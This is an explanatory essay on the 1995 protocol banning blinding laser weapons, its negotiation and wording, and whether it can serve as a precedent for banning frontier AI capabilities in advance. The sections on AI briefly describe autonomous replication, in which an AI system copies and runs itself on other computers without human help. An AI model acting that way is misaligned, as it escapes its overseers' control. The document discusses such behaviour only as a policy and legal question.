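# The 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons as a precedent for banning an AI capability in advance

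## What a preventive ban is

A preventive ban is a prohibition that states agree to before the thing it covers is in wide use. In 1995 states banned the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had fielded them widely. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) cites these lasers as an example of a weapon outlawed before anyone had used it.

Governments took up autonomous weapons in 2013, in the same forum that had produced the laser ban. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without further human action, though states dispute the exact definition. In November 2026 governments ended another conference without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Some proposals to prohibit dangerous abilities in AI systems cite the laser ban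 as their precedent. One such ability is autonomous replication, in which an AI system makes and runs a working copy of itself on other computers without human help. It is unclear why a forum that could ban one weapon early has spent thirteen years on another, and which of the two an AI capability more closely resembles.

### The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

The 1995 ban was adopted under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose founding text is the United Nations' *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (1980). "Conventional" here means not nuclear, chemical or biological. The convention itself sets out the procedures for joining, leaving and adding new rules. The prohibitions are in separate protocols, each on one kind of weapon.

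Any party may propose a new protocol. If a majority of the parties, numbering at least eighteen, agrees, the UN Secretary-General calls a conference open to all states, including those outside the convention. A protocol that the conference adopts enters into force six months after twenty states have consented to it.

A government joining the CCW must accept at least two of its protocols and may decline the rest. UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW* listed 128 parties in March 2025, which had accepted quite different sets of protocols. For example, Israel had accepted the protocol on lasers but not those on incendiary weapons or explosive remnants of war, while South Korea had accepted the one on explosive remnants but not the one on lasers.

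| Protocol | Adopted | Subject | Parties, March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1980 | Fragments that X-rays cannot detect in the body | 121 |
| II | 1980, amended 1996 | Mines, booby-traps and similar devices | 96 (original), 107 (amended) |
| III | 1980 | Incendiary weapons | 117 |
| IV | 1995 | Blinding laser weapons | 111 |
| V | 2003 | Explosive remnants of war | 99 |

Getting a protocol adopted is harder, because the parties decide by consensus. Consensus is a weaker requirement than unanimity. Ebo and Prizeman (2026), in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations*, describe it as the absence of a formal objection, so a state can dislike parts of a text, put its complaints on record and still let the text through. Since joining is a separate step, a reluctant government can stay quiet at adoption and never sign up. But one government that formally objects can block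 adoption. In November 2026, opposition from military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented a negotiating mandate on autonomous weapons.

The consensus rule has a weak legal basis. The word "consensus" does not appear in the convention. Article 8 provides only that new protocols "shall be adopted in the same manner as this Convention", and delegates adopted the convention in 1980 without a vote. According to Rosert's *Majorities, Not Consensus* (2021), they did so because they could not agree on how to vote. Rosert adds that the UN Office of Legal Affairs advised in 1995 that this failure to decide did not bind later conferences, and she proposes a two-thirds majority as a fallback when consensus fails. In a guest post on Disarmament Insight (2011), Tim Caughley of the UN's disarmament research institute accepts that adopting a protocol requires consensus but doubts that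 lesser decisions do.

Rosert cites rule 18 of the conference rules to argue that a majority could make her proposed reform, but in the United Nations' *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) that rule sets only the quorum, the number of states that must take part for the meeting to count. Amending the rules takes "a decision of the Conference", and rule 34 refers all decisions to article 8, the source of the ambiguity. A determined majority could perhaps push the reform through, but so far the parties have acted as if they were bound by consensus.

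States that lose patience with the CCW can negotiate elsewhere. Supporters of bans on anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions concluded treaties in 1997 and 2008 without the agreement of governments that opposed them. After Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty in March 2013, its supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3. The CCW is slow, but Ebo and Prizeman credit its consensus rule with keeping militarily significant states in the negotiations, and a ban on a new weapon is much less useful if the countries able to build it are absent.

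### Superfluous injury and the Martens Clause

Two older legal ideas shaped the argument about blinding lasers. The first goes back to an 1868 declaration in which states meeting in St Petersburg renounced explosive and incendiary projectiles weighing less than 400 grammes. According to its preamble, the only legitimate object of war is to weaken the enemy's forces, and disabling soldiers is enough to do this. A weapon therefore exceeds what war can justify if it uselessly aggravates the suffering of men already disabled or makes their death inevitable. *The Principle of Superfluous Injury or Unnecessary Suffering* (Meyrowitz, 1994) traces this reasoning through the treaties that followed.

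In its modern form, the rule forbids weapons and methods of warfare "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". It mainly protects soldiers, since other rules already forbid attacks on civilians. *General Principles on the Use of Weapons* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012) classes it as customary law in both civil wars and wars between states, so it binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty containing it.

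The rule is difficult to apply because "superfluous" is a comparison. As Meyrowitz observes, one has to ask what the injury is unnecessary *for*, and the answer depends on some notion of military need. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of war, offers some guidance. Its entry *Unnecessary suffering or superfluous injury* lists weapons that inevitably cause serious permanent disability among those the rule affects, and treats the restrictions on laser weapons as a direct result. But not all governments in the 1990s thought the rule was enough. Sweden believed that blinding lasers were already unlawful, yet argued in 1994 that a general principle could not settle the status of a new weapon without a specific treaty provision, as Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* (2015) recounts. The usual argument for a weapon-specific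 ban is that, without one, each government has to judge the weapon for itself and might choose the answer that suits it.

The other idea is the Martens Clause, which dates from the Hague Convention of 1899 and is named after the Russian diplomat Fyodor Martens. Under the clause, civilians and combatants in situations that no treaty covers remain protected by established custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". The preamble to the CCW repeats it. Treaties tend to lag behind technology, so lawyers often invoke the clause when a new weapon appears. The International Court of Justice has called it an effective means of dealing with rapid change in military technology.

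Experts disagree about the legal force of the Martens clause. Some read humanity and public conscience as independent standards, so that a weapon could fail them even if it broke no other rule. Others think they only help lawyers interpret existing rules in new circumstances. Campaigners for the laser ban drew on the clause without settling this. Louise Doswald-Beck, then an ICRC lawyer, told an expert meeting in 1991 that states could restrict a weapon on policy grounds and should take the clause's criteria into account when they did. In June 1995 the European Parliament used the clause's words to condemn deliberate blinding.

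Human Rights Watch concludes that the clause can justify a preventive ban. It was campaigning for a ban on autonomous weapons when it wrote this, and its evidence is mostly the language that speakers used. That language shows that the clause gave opponents of the laser a respectable way to argue their case, but it is much weaker evidence that the clause changed any government's vote.

### Use, transfer, production and possession

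A ban can forbid the use, transfer, production or possession of something. A city worried about burglary, for example, could make it an offence to open other people's doors with a lock pick, to sell or lend one, to make one, or to keep one at home. The police would need different evidence for each offence. Neighbours can see a burglar at work and a sale leaves a receipt, but the police would have to search a house to find a pick kept there.

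Arms treaties differ in which activities they forbid. The laser protocol forbids use and transfer. It does not prevent a party from developing or stockpiling blinding lasers, and it does not provide for inspections, as the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) points out. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes much further. Its full title, as given in the United Nations' *Chapter XXVI. Disarmament*, includes development, production, stockpiling and use.

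The important distinction among preventive bans is between a use ban, which forbids using a thing, and a development ban, which forbids making it. Under a use ban, governments can keep their laboratories closed to foreigners in peacetime and need only promise not to use the weapon in war. This works tolerably well for a weapon that does nothing until a soldier fires it. A development ban covers work in laboratories and factories, so states will want some way of checking on each other before they rely on it. Banning possession raises a further difficulty. Ebo and Prizeman note that, for nuclear arms, a rule about who may hold a weapon has little practical effect unless the states that hold it agree.

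### The design test and the capability test

A ban also has to define which objects it covers. Suppose the city's rule covers tools *designed* to open locks without a key. This is a design test, because it depends on what the maker intended the tool to do. It covers a lock pick but not a screwdriver, even though a burglar can force many doors with a screwdriver. If the rule instead covers any tool that *can* open a locked door, it is a capability test, and the maker's intention is irrelevant. The rule then covers the pick, the screwdriver, the crowbar and most of a carpenter's other tools.

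A design test spares tools made for legitimate purposes, but it requires evidence of purpose, which a manufacturer can obscure, for instance by selling lock picks as a hobby kit. A capability test is harder to evade, but it also covers useful tools, so people who own them have reason to oppose the rule.

Treaty drafters have moved between tests of design and effect, sometimes by changing only a word or so. Meyrowitz notes that the English text of the Hague rules forbade arms "calculated to cause" unnecessary suffering, which suggests intention, while the 1977 version has "of a nature to cause", which does not. The French phrases meant the same thing throughout. In the CCW, the rule on booby-traps uses "designed to", while Protocol I refers to a weapon's "primary effect", although UNODA's summary of it replaces this with "designed to injure". The *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995)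 clearly uses a design test, since it applies to laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness.

Natalie Nunn, a legal consultant, argues for drafting rules around functions and effects in the Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation of AWS* (2026). Her cautionary example is Protocol III, which covers munitions "primarily designed" to start fires or burn people and has led to long disputes over munitions that burn as a side effect. The criticism is fair, but Nunn also holds up the laser protocol as a model, and that protocol relies on design too, so the wording alone can't explain why Protocol III has had these disputes. A more likely explanation is that a laser built to blind is fairly easy to tell apart from a rangefinder, whereas a shell that lays smoke may also burn the people under it.

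One problem with defining a weapon by its function is that a ban on everything with that function can outlaw equipment already in service. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) defines autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. That definition covers mines and some close-in defence systems that militaries have used for years.

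### Frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single general-purpose model can do many different jobs, such as drafting a contract, writing software and answering a chemistry question. To train a model, developers set up a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, feed it huge quantities of text and other data, and have computers repeatedly adjust the values so that the output comes closer to what the training rewards. The final values are the model's weights. They can be copied like any other large file, and anyone with a copy and enough computing hardware can run the model. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training, is often used as a rough measure of the model's capability.

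A model by itself only turns an input into an output. An agent is a model connected to software that lets it issue commands to a computer, read the results and choose the next step until the task is finished. The same weights can power both a chat assistant and an agent.

Developers do not program a language model's abilities one at a time. The first stage of training typically rewards the model for predicting the next piece of text, and predicting text well on every subject draws on whatever skills the text reflects, including some the developer never considered. Later training rewards success at particular tasks, but the skills learned can also apply to other tasks. A model that has learned to repair faulty code has also learned to spot faults, which is useful to someone breaking into a computer. Developers discover much of what a model can do by testing it after training, and they can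 miss an ability because nobody asked the right question or attached the right tool.

This makes both tests awkward to apply. An engineer who builds a blinding laser has to make choices that serve blinding, and those choices leave evidence in the hardware and paperwork. An ability that emerged from general training may have no such designer, so a design test could miss a dangerous model entirely. A capability test would catch the model, but the component skills are often ordinary. To replicate itself, an AI system would have to copy files, get access to a server and start a program there, all of which system administrators do every working day.

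## How the ban on blinding lasers was negotiated

Armies first used lasers in rangefinders, which gunners used from the 1960s to measure the distance to a target by bouncing light off it. Later, armies also used lasers to mark targets for guided bombs. Both kinds of device can accidentally injure people's eyes, because the lens of the eye concentrates the beam on a tiny spot of the retina, making it about 100,000 times more intense. Binoculars increase the damage by gathering more light. McCall (1997), in *Blinded by the Light*, suggests that the idea of a laser weapon may have come from seeing rangefinders disable sensors and blind unwary observers.

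In 1981 Britain's Royal Navy began fitting warships with the Laser Dazzle Sight, which was meant to dazzle attacking pilots into breaking off. Accounts conflict over its use in the 1982 Falklands War. McCall cites a press report linking it to the loss of three Argentine aircraft and a Ministry of Defence spokesman who said there was no evidence that the navy had used it in the war. McCall also cites a later letter in which a British minister admitted that the navy had used it. The US Army had been paying companies to develop laser weapons for helicopters since the mid-1970s.

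Sweden proposed a ban on blinding lasers as early as 1973, without result, according to Arkin (1995), in *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. In 1986 it and Switzerland tried again at the International Conference of the Red Cross, which governments attend alongside the Red Cross societies. Their draft resolution suggested that blinding people with lasers might already be illegal. According to Doswald-Beck (1996), in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, most governments were unaware of such weapons and thought them science fiction, and the few that were interested in having them opposed the wording. The conference settled for a general appeal to take care when developing new weapons. Sweden raised the matter at the UN General Assembly in 1986 and 1987 and met the same indifference.

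Doswald-Beck's article is the fullest account of what followed. She was deputy head of the ICRC's legal division and took part in the talks. No comprehensive official record existed when she wrote, so she relied partly on her own experience.

### The Red Cross expert meetings

After the 1986 conference, the ICRC began searching military journals for signs that anyone was developing lasers to blind people. It found enough to call a meeting of experts, which led to three more.

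In June 1989 laser specialists, eye doctors, psychologists and lawyers met to consider whether anyone was likely to make blinding laser weapons in quantity, whether the weapons would usually blind the people they hit, and whether existing law already forbade them. They judged the problem serious enough to study further. A week earlier, the United States and the Soviet Union had signed an agreement restricting peacetime uses of lasers that might harm each other's forces, though Peters (1996), in *Blinding Laser Weapons*, notes that four incidents involving Soviet ships and American aircraft followed that autumn.

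The next meeting, in May and June 1990, covered the technology and medical effects of laser weapons. The experts learned that the energy and wavelengths needed to destroy a sensor are similar to those that damage an eye. They also heard that a weapon that could only dazzle would be nearly impossible to build, since a beam that dazzles at long range can blind at a shorter one. Goggles offered limited protection, because they block only particular wavelengths and a weapon can fire several.

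The ICRC then had to answer a moral objection from governments opposed to regulation. They said that blinding a soldier was kinder than killing him, and that many ordinary war wounds were as bad as losing one's sight. In November 1990, surgeons, doctors and psychiatrists who had treated war injuries tested these claims against casualty statistics.

Casualty figures weakened the argument that blinding a soldier is better than killing him. Conventional weapons such as rifles kill only about a quarter of their casualties, Peters writes. In studies cited in Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995), about 60 per cent of casualties recovered completely and one in ten was permanently incapacitated. For most soldiers, then, the alternative to permanent blindness was a wound that would heal. No prosthesis can restore sight to a lost eye, sight supplies 80 to 90 per cent of sensory stimulation,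 and the psychiatrists expected severe depression among people who lost it suddenly.

Armies were also unlikely to use lasers instead of bullets. A blinded soldier is easier to shoot, and an attacker some distance away cannot tell whether the beam has worked, so he has reason to fire anyway. The US Army's lawyers wrote in 1994 that soldiers would use lasers only at ranges where the enemy was also exposed to weapons that could kill or injure more severely. They meant this as a defence of the laser, but it suggests that lasers would have added blindness to the other dangers of a battlefield without removing any.

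The same lawyers made a better argument in 1988, which was that wounds often outlast a war and no rule obliges states to design weapons whose injuries heal. This is true of shells and mines. The ICRC replied that a laser aimed at the eyes would disable most of its victims for life, while other weapons do so to only some of theirs. It was still open to dispute whether that difference made the weapon illegal.

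In April 1991, 37 officials from 22 countries, attending in a personal capacity, met with some of the scientists to discuss the law. They could not agree on whether existing rules already prohibited blinding lasers, but the vast majority wanted a specific rule and thought a new protocol to the CCW was the most sensible way to get one. They wanted to act partly because they expected the weapons to spread. The report of the meeting, which Human Rights Watch quotes, estimated that developed countries would be the only ones to have them for 20 or 30 years at most.

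The ICRC drafted a resolution against blinding for the next Red Cross conference, due in late 1991, but the organisers suspended the conference and it did not meet until December 1995. In early discussions, a few governments had wanted the weapons, and many others had seen no urgency or disliked adding to the law of war at all. Some officials accepted limits on harming civilians but had trouble with the idea of limits on harming enemy soldiers. In 1993 the ICRC published the experts' findings and sent them to every state.

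### A place on the landmine agenda

The opportunity for a treaty came from the public outcry over anti-personnel landmines. In 1993, France asked for a conference to review the CCW, and that December, 29 parties wrote to the UN Secretary-General in support. They wanted to strengthen the protocol on mines, and most were reluctant to negotiate about anything else. The letter did not mention lasers, but after persistent pressure from Sweden, it allowed the preparatory group to consider other proposals, including "future Protocols", once the group had made significant progress on mines.

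The preparatory group first discussed new protocols at its third meeting, in August 1994. Sweden proposed to forbid using laser beams against people "with the intention or expected result of seriously damaging the eyesight". The ICRC wanted to avoid arguments about what a soldier had intended or foreseen. Its draft began "Blinding as a method of warfare is prohibited", which would have covered any means of blinding, and added that laser weapons must not be used against eyesight. Twelve of the 13 countries that spoke, including Russia, Germany, Iran and Cuba, supported a ban on using lasers to blind. Many of them insisted that the wording protect rangefinders and target designators.

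That was meant to be the last preparatory meeting before the conference, but the negotiators had fallen behind on landmines and added a fourth in January 1995. All the real negotiation on lasers before Vienna took place at that extra meeting, in two working sessions and an informal discussion that the ICRC arranged.

Several governments said in January that they could accept a ban on blinding with lasers but not on blinding in general, which ruled out the ICRC's text. The chairman then produced a compromise that forbade the use of laser beams to blind people permanently as a method of warfare, and the use of laser weapons "primarily designed to blind". It made an exception for incidental blinding during legitimate use. Both prohibitions contained bracketed words that the delegates had not agreed on, including a possible ban on production.

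By the end of the meeting, 25 countries had expressed support for a protocol. France and Britain were among them, but both feared that soldiers using ordinary lasers might be accused of blinding people deliberately. Only the United States openly opposed any protocol. Michael Matheson, the State Department lawyer on its delegation, said that the difficulties for legitimate lasers would "outweigh any arguable humanitarian benefits to be gained". The group sent the chairman's text on to Vienna with a note that no country was committed to it. Since the conference was likely to require consensus, American opposition alone could have blocked the protocol.

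Outside the meetings, the ICRC had begun a public campaign. The volume of expert reports was too long for most officials, so in September 1994 it issued an eight-page brochure, *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918...Lasers 1990s?*, with a photograph of gassed soldiers from the First World War on the cover. National Red Cross societies lobbied their governments, and the World Medical Association, the World Blind Union and veterans' groups also called for a ban. In June 1995 the European Parliament endorsed a protocol by 247 votes to 3, in a resolution that also covered landmines, and the Organization of African Unity endorsed one in a resolution on mines.

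### Two weapons close to production

In the spring of 1995 Norinco, a Chinese state arms company, offered a blinding laser for sale, the ZM-87 "Portable Laser Disturber", and showed it at arms fairs in Abu Dhabi and the Philippines. The device sat on a tripod, weighed about 33 kilograms and fired at two wavelengths, which made it harder to block with goggles. According to Norinco's specifications, it could injure the naked eye at a range of two to three kilometres, or nearly five with a magnifying sight attached, and cause temporary flash blindness at ten. The sales leaflet listed among its main uses "to injure or dizzy the eyes of an enemy combatant".

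The American equivalent was the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), which Lockheed Sanders had developed for the Army. It weighed 19 kilograms with its power unit and fitted on an M-16 rifle. The Army wanted about 2,500 of them, at $85,000 to $100,000 each. The system's stated purpose was to find and disrupt optical equipment, but the Army acknowledged in its own legal review that it could burn a retina from 3,000 feet (about 900 metres).

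The LCMS was only partly an anti-sensor weapon. If a soldier watches the battlefield on a screen connected to a camera, the beam overloads the camera and does not reach the soldier. But binoculars and simple gunsights contain no electronics to jam. Their glass intensifies the beam and lets it through to the eye, so the weapon worked against this equipment by injuring the person using it.

Much of what the public knew about the American programmes came from Human Rights Watch's *U.S. Blinding Laser Weapons* (May 1995). It identified ten programmes, many previously undisclosed, and warned that the LCMS was about to become the first laser weapon to enter full-scale production in the United States, and probably anywhere. Several others existed as prototypes. The Army had taken two vehicle-mounted Stingray lasers to the 1991 Gulf War but did not use them as weapons, and the special forces had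 a portable model called Dazer.

Doswald-Beck recalls that this news ended "a certain indifference" in ministries that had expected blinding lasers only in the distant future, if ever. The news also confirmed the warning from the 1991 meeting that the weapons would spread beyond a few rich armies. McCall thinks Norinco's marketing may have been the greatest single impetus to the international effort.

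### The American change of policy

Washington was already under some pressure from Congress. Senator Patrick Leahy and Representatives Lane Evans and Ronald Dellums had written to the administration during the winter, asking it to support a protocol. President Clinton replied in February 1995 that a negotiation on lasers might divert attention from landmines. Peters finds this unconvincing, since the three were also among the leading campaigners against mines. On 31 July a group of 51 members of Congress wrote to the Secretary of Defense, William Perry, to urge a policy against deliberate blinding. (Human Rights Watch, which reprinted the letter, counted 48.)

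The Pentagon was reviewing its position by then. It had sent experimental lasers to Somalia in January 1995 to help cover the withdrawal of UN forces, but the American commander there, Lieutenant General Anthony Zinni, prohibited using them to dazzle or flash-blind people. Officers had also complained about the lack of a policy on when to use such weapons. Arkin describes an "intense and often emotional debate" inside the department that summer. Perry found little support among senior officers for blinding as a method of warfare. Jan Lodal, one of his deputy under-secretaries, said afterwards that it made many people uncomfortable and met "no ascertainable military requirements".

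On 1 September, three weeks before the Vienna conference opened, the Pentagon announced its new policy. It prohibited the use of "lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and supported negotiations for a ban. In the rest of the statement, the Pentagon defended lasers used for targeting, rangefinding and communications, and accepted that they would sometimes injure eyes by accident.

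It is hard to say which of these pressures mattered most. Doswald-Beck credits the May report, the press coverage it received and the ICRC's contacts with prompting the Pentagon's review. She worked for one of the campaigning organisations, and Arkin was a consultant to Human Rights Watch, so both had some reason to emphasise the campaign. The Chinese device probably made the campaign's arguments more persuasive, because American officers had long worried about blinding lasers in enemy hands and now anyone with the money could apparently buy one.

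On 31 August, the day before the Pentagon announced its new policy, the Army awarded Lockheed Sanders a $16.8 million contract for 50 LCMS weapons and 25 low-power training versions. Arkin gives a smaller figure, $12 million for 20 weapons, which McCall says was the initial order. Human Rights Watch thought the Pentagon had worded the policy to protect the LCMS. The Army's lawyers had already argued in 1994 that a ban on weapons designed solely to blind would not affect the LCMS, because the weapon primarily affected optical devices.

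Sweden had already used the phrase "specifically designed" in the 1980s, when it called at the General Assembly for a ban on laser weapons "specifically designed for anti-personnel use". The ban's oldest supporter and its main opponent therefore both accepted a design test in principle. The Pentagon added the limit to unenhanced vision, meaning eyes without binoculars or sights.

### The talks in Vienna

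The conference opened on 25 September 1995. By Arkin's count, 37 states were on record in favour of a laser ban before the laser committee first met. The committee's chairman, Ambassador Wolfgang Hoffmann of Germany, wanted to finish quickly because landmines were the conference's main business. He set aside four half-day sessions, held on 26 and 29 September and 3 and 5 October.

China had not yet made its position known. During the preparations it had said little except that the conference should concentrate on landmines, and a Chinese company was selling a blinding laser weapon. Before the conference, Hoffmann and several governments had encouraged China to support a ban. At the first session, China's representative said that his country was ready to negotiate the wording. Doswald-Beck does not explain why. China then took an active part and at one point objected that a German proposal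 was too weak.

The United States proposed defining the banned weapon in the terms of its new policy, but delegations immediately disagreed over the word "specifically". The American delegation said the definition would cover a laser even if blinding was only one of its functions. The French understood the word to mean "exclusively", so that any second purpose would exempt a weapon, and the British preferred "primarily". The ICRC urged the delegates to write the American explanation into the text. After consulting their capitals, the delegates agreed to cover weapons designed to blind "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions". This was an important gain for supporters of the ban, because a manufacturer could not avoid it by adding another use.

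A harder problem was how to stop soldiers from deliberately blinding people with lasers designed for something else. The chairman's January text would have prohibited such use directly. The United States and Britain objected that a soldier who accidentally blinded someone with a rangefinder might face a war crimes charge, and Britain said it would have to restrict normal laser use, which would make other weapons less accurate. Germany replied that the potential victims of blinding mattered more than potential defendants. The fear of prosecution seems exaggerated, since the draft already excused incidental blinding and courts often have to decide whether an act was intentional.

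But the conference needed American and British agreement, so delegates looked for other wording. On 29 September Germany suggested banning *orders* to blind. China objected that this would not cover a soldier who acted on his own initiative, and others pointed out that soldiers give orders too. Hoffmann offered a text that took the idea of "training" from the Pentagon's statement and made the rule an obligation on states. On 3 October a small group revised the text again. Sweden thought the result too vague and that evening asked for one more informal discussion.

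The final compromise, reached at that late meeting, replaced a ban on deliberate blinding with a requirement that states take "all feasible precautions" against causing permanent blindness with their laser systems. The delegates also extended the exception for incidental blinding to lasers used against optical equipment, apparently to win over certain governments. Doswald-Beck writes that she cannot say how the negotiators reached this wording. The states most closely involved presented it to the rest as the only possible version. Nobody contested it on 5 October, though 15 states said they would have liked a stricter protocol.

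Several other proposals depended on how much time was left. Austria wanted to ban transfers because a party might otherwise give the weapon to a state outside the protocol. Some delegations hesitated to open another subject, but enough others pressed for the ban that the hesitant ones asked their capitals for instructions, and negotiators added it at the last session. Ten states wanted to ban production as well. Four objected that a production ban would require verification, which there was no time to negotiate. Negotiators also ran out of time to agree on an Austrian clause on consultations over compliance, which India strongly supported.

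The delegates also had to agree on what "blindness" meant. The United States wanted a numerical definition so that states could tell whether someone had broken the rule. The ICRC brought in John Marshall, a specialist in laser eye injuries. He explained that the usual scale measures how blurred a person's vision is, whereas a laser destroys parts of the retina, and he recommended describing what the victim could no longer do. The delegates kept a figure and added such a description.

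The link with landmines had given the laser proposal its chance, but it also led to the loss of a provision on civil wars. The delegates agreed that the laser protocol should apply in civil wars as well as wars between states, and planned to use the same wording as the revised landmine protocol. The landmine talks broke down before that wording was agreed, so the laser protocol went forward without the provision. It was the only agreement the conference produced in Vienna.

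### The end of the LCMS

On 5 October 1995, as the negotiators in Vienna were settling the text, Deputy Secretary of Defense John White ordered the Army to terminate the LCMS. The Pentagon announced the decision at a briefing on 12 October. Doswald-Beck's article dates the briefing to 1996, but this must be a misprint, because the article appeared in June 1996 and Peters cites the transcript with the 1995 date.

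The cancellation went further than the treaty clearly required. The Army could have argued, much as its lawyers had in 1994, that the exception for lasers used against optical equipment allowed it to keep the weapon. But White decided that the programme did not fit the new policy, and the Pentagon's spokesman said that Perry wanted the United States to take the lead by "swearing off" lasers intentionally designed to blind people. An Army project manager quoted in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Optical warfare* blamed the public stigma of laser weapons for the cancellation and maintained that the LCMS had never been an antipersonnel weapon. Norinco also appeared to have withdrawn its device from the market.

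The conference adopted the protocol on 13 October, before blinding lasers were widely deployed but well after the technology existed. No country was known to have fielded them in significant numbers, and the production contract for the LCMS was five weeks old when White cancelled it. But the British navy had put a dazzling laser on its warships 14 years before the ban, and American military intelligence thought it "highly probable" that lasers had injured eyes in the Iran–Iraq war of the 1980s, possibly when troops aimed rangefinders at each other. This evidence makes too strong a claim that China's delegate later made and Human Rights Watch repeats with approval, that the protocol was the first time in human history that states had outlawed an inhumane weapon before anyone had used it.

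## What the laser protocol forbids and whether it has held

The laser protocol has four articles, which total fewer than 170 words in the certified English text, the United Nations' *Additional Protocol to the Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use* (1995). Article 1 bans a type of weapon, Article 2 imposes a duty of care on anyone using lasers in war, Article 3 exempts incidental blinding, and Article 4 defines blindness.

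### The banned weapon

Article 1 forbids the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, whether blinding is their "sole combat function" or "one of their combat functions". It also forbids parties from transferring such weapons to any state or non-state group, including allies that have joined the protocol.

The words about combat functions settled the argument in Vienna over what "specifically" meant, and they follow the American reading. The ban therefore covers a rifle laser built both to burn out cameras and to blind soldiers. The French reading would have made that laser legal because it was also meant to burn out cameras, and the British reading would have required lawyers to decide which purpose was the main one. According to Doswald-Beck, the ICRC also worried that an ambiguous word would be hard to translate.

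The protocol covers a weapon with several purposes if its designers intended permanent blinding to be one of them. It does less about a weapon that blinds people as a by-product. Human Rights Watch (1995) identified ten American laser programmes whose official function was to disrupt optical devices, from binoculars to infrared sensors, but all ten also appeared able to blind people. Human Rights Watch noted in September 1995 that nearly every government that had spoken publicly about laser weapons denied having or developing any intended primarily to blind people permanently. Under a design test, a government has a complete defence if it can truthfully say that none of a weapon's functions was intended to do so.

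The other limit in Article 1 is that the weapon must be designed to blind "unenhanced vision". At the American delegation's suggestion, the text explains this as the naked eye or an eye with "corrective eyesight devices", meaning glasses or contact lenses. The Americans said they had included the term to exclude systems for countering optical equipment from the ban. Read literally, Article 1 would not cover a laser designed to blind only people using binoculars, because their vision is enhanced.

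### The duty of precaution

Article 2 applies to every military laser, including those that Article 1 permits. Parties must take "all feasible precautions" to avoid permanently blinding people, and must train their forces accordingly. The duty falls on the state because Britain and the United States had feared that soldiers would be charged with war crimes. If a soldier shines a rangefinder into a sentry's eyes, his government's compliance with Article 2 depends on whether it had trained him properly and taken other sensible measures.

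The protocol does not define "feasible". The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *An Amendment and Three Protocols to the 1980 Conventional Weapons Convention* (2008) quotes a definition from the CCW's later protocol on explosive remnants of war. Under that protocol, a precaution is feasible if it is practicable in the circumstances, including military considerations. This definition leaves governments a good deal of discretion. According to Doswald-Beck, commanders at a minimum may not order soldiers to blind people with lasers. Some delegations said informally that practical measures could include switching to eye-safe rangefinders, which a few armies were already introducing.

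It is less clear whether the protocol bans deliberate blinding as such. The draft that Article 2 replaced called blinding a "method of warfare", but the United States rejected the phrase because it had caused difficulties over the Chemical Weapons Convention. Several states said on the record in Vienna that they still understood the protocol to ban blinding as a method of warfare, and Doswald-Beck writes that it "goes without saying" that deliberate blinding is illegal. This is a generous reading, since the text bans one class of weapon and otherwise requires precautions. A prosecutor would probably have to rely on the older rule against unnecessary suffering if a suspect had used an ordinary rangefinder to blind someone.

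### Accidents and binoculars

Article 3 exempts from the ban blinding that is an "incidental or collateral effect" of the legitimate military use of lasers, including their use against optical equipment. Doswald-Beck compares this with the law on bombardment. An army may not attack civilians, but it may attack a military target knowing that civilians nearby could be hurt, provided it takes precautions.

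The comparison works well for cameras, since any injury to a soldier standing in the beam is incidental, but badly for binoculars, which a laser affects only by injuring the person using them. Doswald-Beck argues that blinding someone in this way is direct and deliberate, so Article 3 cannot excuse it.

Her argument has a gap, because a government needs an exception only if a prohibition applies to it, and Articles 1 and 2 protect only unenhanced vision. A lawyer defending the use of lasers against binoculars could argue that neither article applied. In November 1995 the European Parliament also regretted that the protocol's wording left "loopholes" for some blinding lasers, including those that target optical systems.

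In 1996, Doswald-Beck expected governments to refrain voluntarily from introducing anti-optics lasers. Some had been so worried about accusations over rangefinders that she found it hard to imagine them introducing lasers much more dangerous to the eyes. The cancellation of the LCMS, the American rifle-mounted laser, supported her view.

### The eyesight figure

Article 4 defines permanent blindness as irreversible, uncorrectable loss of vision that is "seriously disabling with no prospect of recovery". It equates serious disability with visual acuity of less than 20/200 on the Snellen eye chart, measured using both eyes. A person with 20/200 vision has to stand 20 feet from an object to see it as clearly as someone with normal sight does from 200 feet.

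Delegates considered two visual acuity thresholds, both from the World Health Organization (WHO). Austria proposed the WHO's category of "blindness and low vision", which began below 20/200. The United States proposed the WHO threshold for blindness alone, 20/400, or a twentieth of normal acuity. A soldier left with 20/300 vision is permanently blind under the adopted text but would not have been under the American proposal.

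Neither figure suits laser injuries. As the eye specialist John Marshall pointed out in Vienna, the WHO's definitions owed much to its work on cataracts. If a laser destroys the centre of the retina, the victim loses visual acuity altogether, so the choice between 20/200 and 20/400 makes no difference. If it destroys areas away from the centre, the victim may lose much of the field of vision but still be able to read an eye chart. The requirement to measure both eyes together also leaves out people blinded in one eye. Sir John Wilson, who represented the UN Development Programme in Vienna, agreed with Marshall that the definition should describe the disability in words.

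One delegation that insisted on a figure said its weapons designers needed it. The delegates kept the Snellen scale because no other measure was internationally recognized. They noted in the conference's final declaration that a later meeting might reconsider the definition, including field of vision. The Senate committee's 2008 report does not mention these doubts and calls the definition "consistent with widely accepted ophthalmological standards".

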